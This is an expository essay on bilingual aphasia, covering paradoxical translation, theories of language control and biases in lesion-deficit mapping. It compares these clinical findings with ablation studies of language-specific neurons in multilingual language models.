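On both days, A.D. translated well into the language she could not use spontaneously but badly into the one she could, a pattern called paradoxical translation.

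The loss of her L2 words cannot explain why the patient failed to name pictures in L2 on day 2. That same day she translated well from L1 into L2, which required her to produce L2 words that nobody had just said to her. She also named pictures in L1 that day, so both vocabularies had survived. This argument doesn't depend on whether the language she had trouble speaking changed overnight.

Her other successes are weaker evidence. People can repeat a word from a language they have never learned, so her normal repetition shows little more than that she could hear and pronounce the words. Understanding a word requires knowledge of the language, but recognizing a word is easier than recalling it.

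However, the ratings are coarse, and the paradox was clear on only two days. By day 11 she was translating very poorly in both directions. On day 25 she translated well only into L2, but by then she was naming at least as well in L2 as in L1, so the paradox had gone. A second patient in the 1982 report alternated over weeks instead of days. In the third week, this patient translated excellently into L1 and very poorly into L2, despite naming at least as well in L2.

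### Suppression and thresholds

David Green, a psychologist at University College London and one of Sajid's co-authors, proposed an explanation in 1986. He argued that speaking one language takes effort because the speaker has to suppress the other. To name a picture in L1, a speaker has to suppress the L2 name, which Green calls external suppression. To translate a spoken L2 word into L1, the speaker has to suppress the urge to repeat it, which he calls internal suppression. Both draw on limited resources, possibly neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how strongly brain cells respond to one another. Each task uses up its own supply, which later regenerates.

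On day 2, then, A.D. could still suppress L2 names and the repetition of L1 words, so she could name pictures in L1 and translate into L2. But she lacked the resources to suppress L1 names or the repetition of L2 words, so she could not name pictures in L2 or translate into L1. By day 3 the shortages had reversed.

This account fits all four results, but with four separate supplies it could have fitted almost any other combination. Her errors would be a harder test. If she could not suppress L1, she should have answered in L1 when asked for L2, rather than falling silent or searching for a word. Her naming should also have got worse during a long session and improved after a rest.

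Paradis has a different explanation, the activation threshold hypothesis. A word becomes available when it receives enough stimulation, and the amount it needs is its threshold. Each use lowers the threshold, which then slowly rises again, so people find recently and frequently used words more easily. Hearing a word provides stimulation from outside, whereas a speaker who wants to say it must generate all the stimulation internally. Suppose deciding to say a word supplies 7 units and hearing it supplies 12. If the threshold is 6, the speaker can both say and understand the word. If brain damage raises the threshold to 10, the patient still understands the word but can't say it, and at 15 the patient can do neither.

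Paradis suggests that aphasia raises the thresholds for a whole language, or for one part of it such as its grammar. This explains why A.D. understood and repeated words in a language that she could not speak, and changing thresholds could explain the alternation. But she translated in the opposite way to what the hypothesis predicts. On day 2 her L2 words were too hard to activate for naming, so translating into L2 should have failed too. Translating into L1 should have been easy, since she understood L2 and could produce L1. Hearing an L1 word might partly activate its L2 equivalent, which would explain why she could translate into L2, but not why she failed to translate into L1.

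Under this hypothesis, lost access can also be hard to distinguish from lost knowledge. If damage permanently raised every threshold in a language too high to reach, the patient would neither speak nor understand it, and an observer could not tell whether the knowledge itself had been destroyed.

### Switching without aphasia

If control of languages is separate from knowledge of them, some patients should speak both languages well but be unable to choose between them. S.J., an Italian engineer with a tumour in the left frontal lobe, whose first language was Friulian, fits this description. According to Sajid and colleagues, he processed clauses normally in both languages but could not stop switching into Friulian, even with someone who spoke only Italian. *Individual differences in control of language interference in late bilinguals are mainly related to general executive abilities* adds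 that he had no aphasia and switched between utterances, not within them, and that tests showed his behaviour was independent of any disorder of intellect or attention.

S.J.'s case is good evidence that control over languages can fail on its own, but it is weaker evidence about selective loss, because he had not lost a language.

Surgeons have produced a similar switch with an electric current. *Intraoperative Brain Mapping in Multilingual Patients* describes a 44-year-old man whose first language was French and who had later learned Chinese. When surgeons stimulated a spot in his left frontal lobe, he changed from French to Chinese. The review takes his lack of hesitation and the reversibility of the effect as signs of a switching mechanism, though he may have used Chinese because the current had blocked his French. If the surgeons had recorded only whether he could name pictures in French,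 they might have mapped the spot as a French site.

### Does a control problem explain the missing language?

Green, Grogan and colleagues (2010), in *Language control and parallel recovery of language in individuals with aphasia*, looked for control problems in two patients whose languages had recovered in parallel. They compared the patients, who both spoke English as a non-native language, with healthy bilinguals. The patients had to tell English words from invented ones and do a Stroop task in each language. In a Stroop task, people typically name the ink colour of a word that means a different colour. The patients also did a non-verbal flanker task, in which people usually report which way an arrow points while ignoring the arrows beside it.

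One patient, with damage deep in the left hemisphere, had unusual difficulty with conflict in the verbal tasks but not in the flanker task. The other, with extensive damage to the left parietal lobe, came closer to normal on the Stroop task than on the other two tasks. The researchers conclude that the patients had different control impairments.

Control problems can therefore occur when both languages are equally impaired. This extends Green's account to the most common pattern of recovery, but makes it harder to explain selective loss with the same account. If a patient who has lost one language does badly on a Stroop task, the control problem may have caused the loss or merely accompanied it.

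Radman, Mouthon and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of the Cognitive Control System in Recovery from Bilingual Aphasia*, support the control account but acknowledge that the evidence is sparse, because clinicians rarely test control in people with aphasia. They describe two cases with conflicting results. One patient had a stroke that mainly damaged the left basal ganglia, and her first language suffered more than her second, although she had used the first more. The clinicians who reported the case suggested that she was stuck in her second language. But she performed normally on a card-sorting test that requires switching between sorting rules. She took it a year after the stroke, so an early control problem might have disappeared by then. The other patient had spoken French and Dutch from early on, and the Dutch was worse after damage to the left thalamus. This patient did badly on a flanker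 task, as a control account would predict.

Radman and colleagues followed patients from about one month to four months after their brain injuries. Eleven joined the study, but only five could be included in the analysis. Three of the five recovered both languages, one improved only in L1 and one only in L2. Brain scans taken while they named pictures suggested stronger connections between language areas and control areas for the language that recovered better. This is consistent with control helping recovery, but a language that recovered for other reasons might also engage the control areas more.

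Not everyone with bilingual aphasia has trouble switching between languages. In *Voluntary Language Switching in the Context of Bilingual Aphasia*, patients who were free to choose a language switched as often as healthy people did. The patients had mild or moderate aphasia, so more severe cases may differ.

Paradis has suggested a cause of unequal loss that doesn't involve control. People learn their first language mostly without paying attention to its rules, but they often study a later one at school, where they memorize rules they can explain. Aphasia may damage the automatic skill in both languages and spare the conscious knowledge of rules. The patient could then speak the school language better than the first, even if they used to know it less well. In that case the patient would have lost part of the first language itself, and better control would not restore it.

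### A simulation of A.D.

Sajid and colleagues simulated a bilingual speaker to test whether a loss of control could produce A.D.'s pattern. Their program uses active inference, which treats behaviour as the result of forming beliefs about the causes of sensations and choosing actions to match. It has 12 concepts, such as cat and hat, each with an English and a French word. Its three tasks are naming pictures, repeating words and translating them. In every trial it receives a picture or a spoken word, infers which language the answer should be in, and then takes one of two actions, answering in L1 or answering in L2.

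Without deleting any words, the researchers lowered the program's sensory precision, which is the confidence with which it infers causes from sensory input. In many models of this kind, precision is an exponent ω. The program raises each probability to the power ω and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that, after a certain word, the program normally assigns a 90% probability to the speaker using L1. With ω = 0.5, that probability falls to 75%, and with ω = 0.1 it falls to about 55%, which is close to chance. Returning ω to 1 restores the original 90%.

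Sajid and colleagues used precisions of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and alternated which language was affected. They tested the program on nine simulated days, with five items for each of the three tasks in each language. An undamaged copy got everything right. On day 3, when precision was low for L1, the damaged copy answered in L2 when the task was to name pictures in L1, and in L1 when the task was to translate from L1 into L2. It could still repeat words in both languages and translate from L2 into L1. This matches A.D.'s third day. On day 4, the simulation showed the reverse pattern.

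The simulation shows that a speaker can have A.D.'s combination of successes and failures without losing any words from either language. Lowering precision for one language disrupts both naming in that language and translating out of it, so the two symptoms could have a single cause.

The simulation does not show that this is what happened to A.D. The researchers made the precision alternate, so the simulation does not explain why her languages changed places. They say that losing precision is enough to produce the pattern but has not been shown to be necessary, and that changing the program's expectations about the target language might produce it just as well. They link sensory precision to the neuromodulator acetylcholine based on other research, but the simulation does not test that link.

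The program was also limited to choosing between L1 and L2, so it could not simulate difficulty finding a word, silence or the wrong word in the right language. Researchers could compare the errors of a simulation that allowed these failures with the mistakes patients make. They could also test lost knowledge as a rival explanation by deleting words from that simulation and leaving precision unchanged.

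In *Computational Models for Bilingual Aphasia*, Chen, Cao and Cheng (2026) reviewed 42 publications and found only one study that had damaged a model to simulate problems with both language switching and translation. They also caution that a cause demonstrated in a model depends on the model's design, so the demonstration does not prove that the same cause operates in the brain.

### Language models that answer in another language

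An ablated language model can show partial failures similar to A.D.'s. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, started from evidence that the middle layers of a multilingual model represent sentences with the same meaning in similar ways, whatever the language. Early layers would then have to move a Japanese sentence into this shared region, and late layers would have to move the answer back into Japanese. Tezuka and Inoue looked for the neurons that make these moves in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each.

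Every feed-forward neuron adds a fixed list of numbers v to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation α. The researchers asked whether this addition brings the stream closer to a target C, the average position of sentences in the region of interest:

score = average of [cos(h + αv, C) − cos(h, C)]

Here h is the state of the stream before the feed-forward layer, and cos measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A positive score means the neuron moves the stream towards the target. For each language, the researchers selected the 1,000 neurons in the first 20 layers that scored highest with the shared region as the target. These can be called inbound neurons. They also selected 1,000 outbound neurons in the last 12 layers, with that language's region as the target. Each set is about 0.2% of a model's neurons.

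Zeroing the inbound neurons made the models worse at answering questions. On Italian questions that Llama-3-8B had answered fairly well, its average score fell from 0.64 to 0.15, whereas zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it by only 0.04. The drop was much smaller in Korean, from 0.64 to 0.58. On a harder multiple-choice exam in Japanese, the same model's score fell from about 20% to zero. Random guessing would have scored above zero, so the damaged model had probably stopped producing usable answers, which makes its score weak evidence of what it still knew.

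The outbound neurons are more relevant to A.D. After zeroing them, Tezuka and Inoue asked the models to write short texts. Given a Japanese prompt for an email apologizing to a supervisor for a missed deadline, Llama-3-8B wrote a suitable email in English. Mistral-7B was given an Italian prompt for a complaint to a seller about faulty goods. Before the ablation, it had answered in Italian as if it were the seller. Afterwards it wrote the complaint, but in English. Aya Expanse, the third model, answered a Japanese question about climate change in Chinese and a Korean question about overpopulation in a mixture of Korean and Japanese.

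Without the outbound neurons, the models in these examples could still process the request and produce a relevant answer. The neurons therefore did not contain everything the models needed to use Japanese or Italian.

However, Llama-3-8B produced gibberish for many prompts, Mistral-7B became less fluent, and Aya Expanse often repeated itself. The researchers judged 50 texts per language by hand, using machine translation for languages they did not know well. They did not report how often the output language changed.

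The examples also leave open whether the outbound neurons select Japanese or help to store it. If they held the links between meanings and Japanese words, a model without them might still interpret the question but answer in English because it could no longer produce the Japanese words. This is a real possibility because most outbound neurons are in the final layer, close to where the model outputs its next token. A.D. could produce words from her missing language when she translated, which ruled out this explanation for her. Tezuka and Inoue did not report a similar test.

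### Adding a language's usual activations

*Language Arithmetics* comes closer to separating selection from storage, because it forces models into a language as well as out of one. The researchers used LAPE to find neurons for 21 languages. They then asked six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", in each language and tried to make the model answer in a different one. For this they set the neurons for the question's language to zero or a small negative value, and changed the activation aᵢ of each neuron for the desired language to

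aᵢ + bᵢ

where bᵢ is the neuron's average activation on text in that language. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B in German how it was, it answered in Japanese that it was fine.

This method produced the desired language in 55.4% of attempts at best. Adding activations without suppressing the question's language worked in 43.3%. The method was more successful for languages with a lot of training text, such as Chinese and German, than for those with little.

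The researchers also tried replacing each activation with its average instead of adding the average to it. This worked less often, in at most about 43% of attempts, but it is better evidence about whether these neurons store the language. A neuron whose activation is fixed at one value cannot carry any information about the sentence. It can make Japanese words more likely in general, but it can't help choose between the Japanese words for "fine" and "tired". When a model still writes a sensible Japanese answer, the information needed to choose each word must come from other parts of the network, and the fixed neurons are acting more like a signal to use Japanese than like a store of it.

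That argument depends on the answers being sensible, which the success rates don't measure. A program only identified the language of each answer, so a string of common Japanese phrases would count as a success. The researchers acknowledge that they had not properly tested how fluent the forced answers were. The same neurons might also have a second role when researchers don't manipulate them, because their activations then vary from word to word.

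In another experiment, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B 70 questions in English and suppressed the neurons for one language after another. With the English neurons suppressed, the model sometimes answered in Spanish, French or Russian. With the French neurons suppressed too, it answered mostly in Russian, with some Italian, Spanish and Arabic. After several more languages were suppressed, it switched to Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese. The researchers call these fallback languages. Some answers in English, French and Spanish persisted throughout.

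The researchers produced these fallbacks by setting the neurons to −1 in Llama-3.1-8B and to −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, because setting them to zero did not work. A negative activation reverses what the neuron normally adds to the residual stream, so it can push the model away from English, while a zero only removes a push towards it. Llama-3.1-8B still answered in English with the neurons set to zero, so they can't have been its only store of English. LAPE had linked at most 151 neurons to English in that model.

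Together, the two studies make it plausible that many language-specific neurons select which language a model uses. The evidence is better for some of the neurons in *Language Arithmetics* than for the outbound neurons, because adding a constant can switch a model to a language but cannot specify the sentences it produces. Neither study rules out that some neurons both select a language and help produce its sentences.

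### Testing an ablated model like A.D.

A.D.'s examiners learned more by giving her several tasks in each language than they could have learned from naming alone. Researchers could do the same with an ablated model, starting with perplexity. If the text so far is in French, the probability of the correct next word is the product of two others:

p(word) = p(French) × p(word, given French)

The first factor is the probability that the model continues in French, and the second is the probability that it chooses the right word if it does. Damage to either can have the same effect, as these invented figures show.

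| | Intact model | Selection damaged | Knowledge damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of continuing in French | 98% | 10% | 98% |
| Probability of the right word, given French | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| Probability of the right word | 19.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

If every word were like this one, perplexity would rise about tenfold in both damaged models. A weaker tendency to continue in French could likewise explain some or all of the tripled perplexities in the distribution-aware study. Researchers could measure the two factors separately, although this is easier for Japanese and English than for French and English, which share many tokens.

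Another way to score given text is to compare two French continuations. After "la maison est", a model that has learned French agreement should give "blanche" a higher probability than "blanc". Dividing one probability by the other cancels the first factor, because both words are French. If the ablation leaves this ratio unchanged over many pairs, the model has kept its knowledge of agreement, even if it now rarely writes French.

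Other tests are closer to A.D.'s tasks. The table shows the results to expect if the ablation has damaged only the model's ability to select French, and those to expect if it has destroyed most of the model's knowledge of French.

| Test | Only selection damaged | Knowledge destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between correct and incorrect French | Close to normal | Poor |
| Answer questions put in French, in any language | Close to normal | Poor |
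| Translate from French into English | Close to normal | Poor |
| Translate from English into French | May succeed | Poor |
| Answer freely in French | Often answers in another language | Broken French or another language |
| Continue an answer after its first French words | Improves | Stays poor |

Researchers should score the content of answers to French questions separately from the language they are written in, or use multiple choice so that the model doesn't have to write French. *Language Arithmetics* measured the effect of adding activations using translation, question answering and reading comprehension tasks, which would also be suitable for testing a model after an ablation.

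Translation into French is the closest equivalent of A.D.'s most revealing success. A model that answers French questions in English but translates accurately into French must still have the French words it uses. The instruction to translate also names French, which may be enough to overcome weak selection of the language. Researchers should therefore also test the model with French questions and an explicit instruction to answer in French. If this restores good French, the ablation has mainly affected the model's default choice of language.

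The researcher can give a stronger cue by writing the first few words of a French answer and letting the model continue. If only the model's ability to select a language is damaged, the opening should lead it to choose French, and the rest should be fluent. A model that has lost its French would return to English or continue badly. Because a model can copy what it has just read, the researcher should vary the length of the opening and score only words and constructions that do not appear in it. For the same reason, a model's ability to repeat a French sentence would be as weak a sign of knowledge as A.D.'s ability to repeat a word.

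Researchers should score comprehension and production separately, because an ablation could destroy the knowledge needed to write French but not the knowledge needed to read it. Running the same tests in English, and repeating them after removing random neurons instead, would show whether the ablation had damaged the whole model rather than just its French.

Success on these tests is more informative than failure. If the model writes good French after a cue, the knowledge it used must be stored outside the ablated neurons. If it fails every test, those neurons may have stored the knowledge, or they may have been the only route to knowledge stored elsewhere. Failure would be equally ambiguous in a patient whose thresholds had all risen too high to reach.

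## When the damaged part is not where the function lies

Damage can disrupt an ability that the damaged part never provided. A stroke destroys many patches of tissue at once, and perhaps only one of them matters for the symptom. It can also leave healthy regions without the signals they need. Concluding that a lost language was located at the site of the lesion assumes that neither has happened. Simulations now show roughly how inaccurate this conclusion can be in stroke patients, and conclusions drawn from ablated models are open to some of the same errors.

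### Strokes follow arteries

To find the region behind a symptom, researchers usually line up the brain scans of many patients and divide the brain into small cubes called voxels. For each voxel, they test whether the symptom is more common in patients with damage there than in patients without that damage. The voxels that pass the test form a map of the regions linked to the symptom. This method treats every voxel separately, although a blocked artery kills all the tissue it supplies and so damages many voxels together.

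Suppose that damage to either half of region A causes a symptom and region B plays no part in it. B lies close to the artery, so any stroke that reaches A also destroys B. Of 100 patients, 20 have damage to B and the front half of A, 20 to B and the back half of A, and 60 have damage elsewhere.

| Place tested | Symptom in patients with damage there | Symptom in the other patients |
|---|---|---|
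| Front half of A | 20 of 20 | 20 of 80 |
| Back half of A | 20 of 20 | 20 of 80 |
| B | 40 of 40 | 0 of 60 |

Damage to B predicts the symptom perfectly, and damage to each half of A predicts it less well. With 1,000 patients the proportions would be the same, and the evidence for B would look even stronger.

Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured the size of this error using real stroke lesions. Nobody knows the true location of a function well enough to check a map against it, so they simulated the symptoms. They took the lesions from the scans of 581 stroke patients at University College London Hospitals and flipped them onto a single hemisphere. For each of 90,469 voxels, they labelled every patient whose lesion included that voxel as having the symptom, then ran the standard analysis to see where it would place the cause.

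On average, the centre of the resulting region lay 15.7 mm from the true voxel. The errors followed the branches of the arteries. They tended to move locations from the cortex into the white matter beneath it, and from the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes towards the middle cerebral artery. The average error was 15.9 mm for a more realistic symptom, which appeared in 90% of patients who had lost at least a fifth of a given cortical area.

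This error is larger than the sites that French surgeons mapped in bilingual patients, each of which covered less than a square centimetre. If French and English depended on neighbouring sites fed by the same artery, a map based on strokes could show them as one shared site.

The distortion can be worse when a symptom has more than one possible cause. In another simulation by Mah and colleagues, the deficit followed damage to either Brodmann area 44, part of Broca's area in the frontal lobe, or area 39 in the parietal lobe. Researchers have proposed both areas as causes of visuospatial neglect, in which patients ignore one side of space. The standard analysis placed the cause mostly outside both areas, centred on the superior temporal gyrus, which had played no part in the simulation. An earlier study of real patients had located neglect in that gyrus. Mah and colleagues conclude that two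 areas like 39 and 44 could have produced the earlier result, but not that these two are the true causes.

Repeating the study with new patients will reproduce the error, because their arteries branch in much the same way. *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping* (Xu, Jha and Nachev, 2018) explains this with an imaginary disease that destroys single voxels at random. With enough patients, a voxel-by-voxel analysis would find the right places, even for functions that depend on several areas. With real strokes, the same analysis goes wrong even for a function that depends on one voxel, so the bias comes from the shape of the lesions rather than the complexity of the brain.

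### Attempts to correct the maps

Mah and colleagues recommend analysing all the voxels together, so that a program can take account of which ones strokes tend to damage together. This multivariate approach identified both true areas in their simulation of neglect. However, it needs hundreds or thousands of patients, and it cannot separate areas that are always damaged together, so no analysis of the 100 patients in the invented example above could rule out B.

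Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024), in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, tested the recommendation on the same 581 patients. They divided the cortex into 41 areas, simulated symptoms with known causes, and compared two multivariate methods with two that test each area separately. In the simplest case, damage above a threshold in a single area caused the symptom. In judging whether an area was involved, the two methods that test areas separately were right 33% and 48% of the time, and both multivariate methods were right every time.

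The advantage shrank in a harder case, in which performance declined gradually with damage to areas 39 and 44. The multivariate methods were right 26% and 33% of the time, against 22% and 29% for the others. These scores make the multivariate methods look worse than they were, because any credit given to a wrong area, however small, counted as a mistake. The multivariate methods assigned 10% and 20% of their total credit to wrong areas, while the separate tests assigned about 90%.

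The comparison also avoided one source of error. Zavaglia and colleagues used the same 41 areas to define the causes and to draw the maps, so a mistake within an area could not appear. Parashkev Nachev, a co-author of all three of these studies, had objected in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis* (2014) that dividing the brain into large regions hides the bias inside them.

A larger comparison was less favourable to every method. In *Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion‐Symptom Mapping Analyses*, Moore, Rorden and colleagues (2026) ran 384,780 simulated analyses with scans from 959 patients. The true cause of the simulated deficit was always damage within a sphere about 2 cm across. A third of the voxel-by-voxel analyses that found anything significant missed the sphere entirely. On average, 96% of the significant voxels lay outside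 it, and even the best design only reduced this to 84%. Some of that excess is hard to avoid, since a stroke bigger than the sphere also destroys the tissue around it.

Multivariate analysis did not solve the problem. It put a smaller share of the map outside the sphere than matched voxel-by-voxel analyses did (93.6% against 98.5%), but it also found less of the sphere (15% against 24%). Larger samples covered more of the true region but also produced a higher share of false voxels. Having more patients with damage to that region improved every measure.

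Moore and colleagues also got better results when they corrected for lesion size. Nachev had argued that such corrections make the error worse, because strokes that reach the cortex tend to be larger, so the correction biases the results against the cortex. The later simulations do not support this as a general rule. In Zavaglia and colleagues' study, correcting for size raised the accuracy of one separate-test method from 48% to 71%.

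These maps can therefore suggest roughly where a language problem arises, but they are too coarse to separate two languages whose sites lie a centimetre or two apart. Most reports of selective loss are even weaker evidence of location. They describe one patient with one lesion, so there are no other lesions to compare to find out which part of the damage mattered.

### Mapping a network instead of a place

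Patients with the same symptom often have damage in different places. Lesion network mapping, introduced in 2015, tries to explain this by looking for a network that all the lesions have in common. In The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, the neuroimaging researcher Janine Bijsterbosch explained that the method was appealing because it gave a reason why two distant lesions could cause the same condition.

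The method borrows its connections from other people. Researchers use scans of about 1,000 healthy volunteers at rest to calculate how closely activity in each region correlates with activity in every other region. For each patient, they look up the regions that correlate with the site of the lesion. They then add up or average the results:

map(r) = Σₛ C(lesion of patient s, r)

Here C(i, r) is the average correlation between regions i and r in the healthy volunteers. The only information about the patients in the formula is where their lesions are.

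A hypothetical brain has four regions, P, Q, R and a hub, H. Each region has a correlation of 1 with itself. P, Q and R each have a correlation of 0.6 with H and 0.1 with one another. The table shows the average map for three invented conditions.

| Lesion sites | Value at P | Value at Q | Value at R | Value at H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Q and R | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
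| P, Q and R | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

No patient had a lesion in H, but it comes out highest in all three because it correlates with every other region. As lesions cover more of the brain, the map comes to show little more than how strongly each region correlates with the rest.

van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, argue that this has happened throughout the literature. They re-analysed 102 published maps for a wide range of conditions, and 78 of them significantly resembled a plain map of each region's total connectivity. For one map of aphasia, based on 20 patients, the correlation was 0.74. The researchers also replaced lesions that disturb patients' sense of controlling their own actions with lesions in random places. The new maps typically had a correlation of 0.84 with the original. Where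 they had the lesion data, 70 of 78 maps failed to differ significantly from what random lesions would produce.

Users of the method replied within weeks. Askham (2026), in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, reports that Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox of Harvard Medical School re-analysed their data and concluded that the maps are specific to each condition. Siddiqi says he and his colleagues already account for the overlap with statistical tests that the critics did not apply. These include specificity tests, which compare the lesions behind one condition with those behind others. Van den Heuvel answers that no extra test can fix a method that draws every network from the same set of connections. Fox, one of the method's original developers, concedes that his group had never published a clear guide to its analyses.

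*Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence than either side's general argument. The researchers moved each patient's lesions to random places 10,000 times, preserving their sizes, shapes and amount of overlap, and kept only the parts of the real map that exceeded the random ones. Parts of the maps for visual deficits, amnesia and stuttering survived in plausible places, such as the visual cortex for visual deficits. Nothing survived for migraine, for a mixture of lesions from ten conditions, or for artificial lesions.

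So the method can detect real networks, but a published map is evidence of one only if it outperforms maps made from random lesions. The migraine map's failure is hard to interpret because the map was based on only 11 locations. Cui, Zhu and colleagues studied ten conditions, but aphasia was not one of them, so their results do not validate the aphasia map. Even a valid aphasia map would not separate two languages unless researchers compared patients who had lost one with patients who had lost the other.

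### Healthy tissue that no longer works normally

A perfect map of the dead tissue would still not show how the damage affects surviving tissue. Constantin von Monakow, the neurologist who named this effect diaschisis early in the twentieth century, thought that an intact region stops working when it loses its usual input from a damaged one. For example, a stroke on one side of the cerebrum can reduce activity in the undamaged opposite half of the cerebellum. Such effects can fade, so a language that returns after a few weeks may have depended on tissue that was never destroyed, as Pitres supposed.

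Poor blood flow can cause a similar error. Hillis and colleagues (2002), in *Subcortical aphasia and neglect in acute stroke*, found that patients with aphasia after a stroke deep in the brain also had too little blood reaching the cortex. The Galician speaker who kept her Spanish and the woman who lost her Italian dialect both had deep damage. Before concluding that the basal ganglia support a first language, a doctor would want to check that the cortex above them was working normally.

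A lesion can also cut the path between two healthy regions. In 1892 the French neurologist Jules Dejerine described a man who could write but could not read, not even what he had just written. His writing showed that he still knew the letters. The damage had kept visual information from reaching the language areas. If Dejerine had tested only reading, he might have concluded that the lesion had destroyed the man's memory of letters.

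Neurosurgery lets researchers study disconnection more directly. *Convergent causal mapping unravels distinct frontal networks for visuospatial selective attention* compared the connections that surgeons had cut in 15 patients against the attention problems that followed. Group maps of strokes are a poorer guide because their bias tends to shift locations from the cortex into the white matter, where the long connections run. Nachev thinks this bias alone could explain why so many published studies implicate white matter. A stroke map that points to a pathway may therefore reflect either a real disconnection or a cortical location that the bias has shifted.

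Martha Farah, a cognitive neuroscientist, questioned a more general assumption in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain* (1994), which she called the locality assumption. Neuropsychologists usually assume that after damage the remaining parts keep working as they did before, so that the patient behaves like a normal mind with one piece missing. This assumption fails if the parts constantly influence one another.

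One of Farah's examples concerns patients with damage to one parietal lobe. They are especially slow to notice a target on the side opposite the damage if a cue has just drawn their attention to the other side. Psychologists had inferred that the parietal lobe contains a mechanism for disengaging attention. Farah described a simulated network that had no such mechanism, in which the two sides competed for attention. When the researchers weakened one side, a cue on the healthy side gave that side an advantage that the weakened one could hardly overcome, so the network was slow to disengage, as the patients are.

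A simulation only shows that another explanation is possible, so the parietal lobe may still have such a mechanism. But some patients give the idea of competition more support. Xu and colleagues point out that further damage, to an area in the opposite frontal lobe that helps direct the eyes, can completely reverse neglect caused by parietal damage. A second injury could not restore what the first had destroyed, so part of the original problem must have come from healthy tissue that the first injury had left unopposed.

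A language might fail in the same way if the lesion removed something that suppressed the other language. Researchers could test for this in a model. If ablating one set of neurons ruins the model's French, and also weakening its English restores the French, then the first set cannot have stored the French.

### Donkey Kong transistors

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely. The chip ran the Apple I computer, and a nearly identical one ran Atari's game console. Using a simulation of the 6502's 3,510 transistors and their connections, they disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each of the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

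Disabling a transistor made no difference in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. The other 385 transistors mattered for only one or two of the games. Disabling some of these stopped only one game, and which game stopped depended on the transistor. A neuropsychologist would call this an unusually clean double dissociation, since greater fragility in one game could not explain it.

Yet each of these transistors belongs to a circuit that does some simple job, such as adding two numbers, and is not specific to any game. Disabling the transistor breaks only one game if only that game needs the job. Atari games were stored on cartridges, and the processor read their instructions from there. A transistor can therefore be necessary for only Donkey Kong, out of the three games, without storing any part of it.

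The example proves that we cannot generally infer a specific function, or storage, from a selective loss. The weaker claim still holds, because the transistors were necessary for the game that stopped, but it is relative to the three games. Jonas and Kording doubt that it would carry over to others, and a fourth game might well need one of the "Donkey Kong transistors". The neurons that appeared specific to Chinese until researchers added Japanese had the same problem.

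Jonas and Kording partly blame the choice of games as a test, because starting a game takes many different operations. They think the lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation. For a language model, predicting French text is like running a whole game. Choosing between "blanc" and "blanche" is closer to a single operation, though it still needs more than one.

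One objection is that a processor differs from a trained network. Engineers designed the chip to use the same circuits for every program, and running Donkey Kong did not change its transistors. Training does change a network's weights, so a neuron can become specialized for French. The chip is also far more fragile. Removing a single transistor stopped everything 44% of the time, whereas removing one neuron from a large language model usually makes almost no difference. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains have redundancy and robustness that the processor lacks.

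We cannot use the processor to estimate how often such inferences fail in a trained network, so the objection is right on that point. But the inferences may still be unreliable there. For example, the code neurons that Armstrong and colleagues removed seemed specific to code until the tests included arithmetic.

### Lesions without arteries

Mah and colleagues suggest studying small lesions that do not overlap as one way to avoid the bias in stroke maps, but such lesions are rare in patients. In a language model, researchers choose the lesions, so they can make as many of this kind as their computing time allows.

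Most experiments on languages give up part of this advantage by removing hundreds or thousands of neurons together. The search method then determines which neurons are damaged together, as the blocked artery does in a stroke. Suppose a search selects 500 "Hindi neurons". Perhaps 450 of them merely respond to the Hindi script and contribute little, and the model's Hindi depends mostly on the other 50. Removing all 500 damages the model's Hindi, and the researchers attribute the damage to all of them. A second team that runs the same search on another model may repeat the mistake. The experiments by Verma and colleagues with Hindi in two scripts suggest that such a mixture is quite likely. Researchers could identify the neurons that matter by removing different random subsets of the 500 and comparing the damage.

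A search for neurons that prefer French can also mislead if the same measurements are used both to select the neurons and to confirm their preference. If none of 100,000 neurons preferred French and the measurement errors followed a bell curve, the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons would still average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. Testing the selected neurons on new text exposes this error, but not a bias that both sets of texts share, such as all the French coming from novels.

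Researchers may select neurons that matter more for one language than for another, then find that removing them harms that language more. If this holds on new text, it confirms that the selection worked. It is weaker evidence that the model is organized by language, because for almost any two kinds of text, a search through so many neurons might find some whose removal harms one more than the other. The random lesions of Cui, Zhu and colleagues suggest a control. Researchers could repeat the whole search on texts sorted by something other than language, and check whether removing the French or English neurons has a more selective effect. Armstrong and colleagues did something similar with school subjects, and found no comparable groups of neurons.

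### Effects on later layers

Farah's locality assumption also fails in transformers. Most models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before it enters an attention or feed-forward block. Suppose the stream contains only two numbers, a 3 written by a component that responds to French and a 4 written by one that tracks the topic. The length of this list is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so rescaling it to a length of 1 gives 0.6 and 0.8. If a researcher zeroes the French component, the list becomes 0 and 4, which rescales to 0 and 1. The topic signal entering the next block is now 25% stronger, even though the topic component's output is still 4.

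A real stream has thousands of numbers, so removing one small component barely changes the scale. Removing a large one, or a thousand at once, can give every later block inputs unlike those it was trained on. This may be why the damaged Qwen model in the study by Cui, Sun and colleagues made confident errors instead of becoming uncertain.

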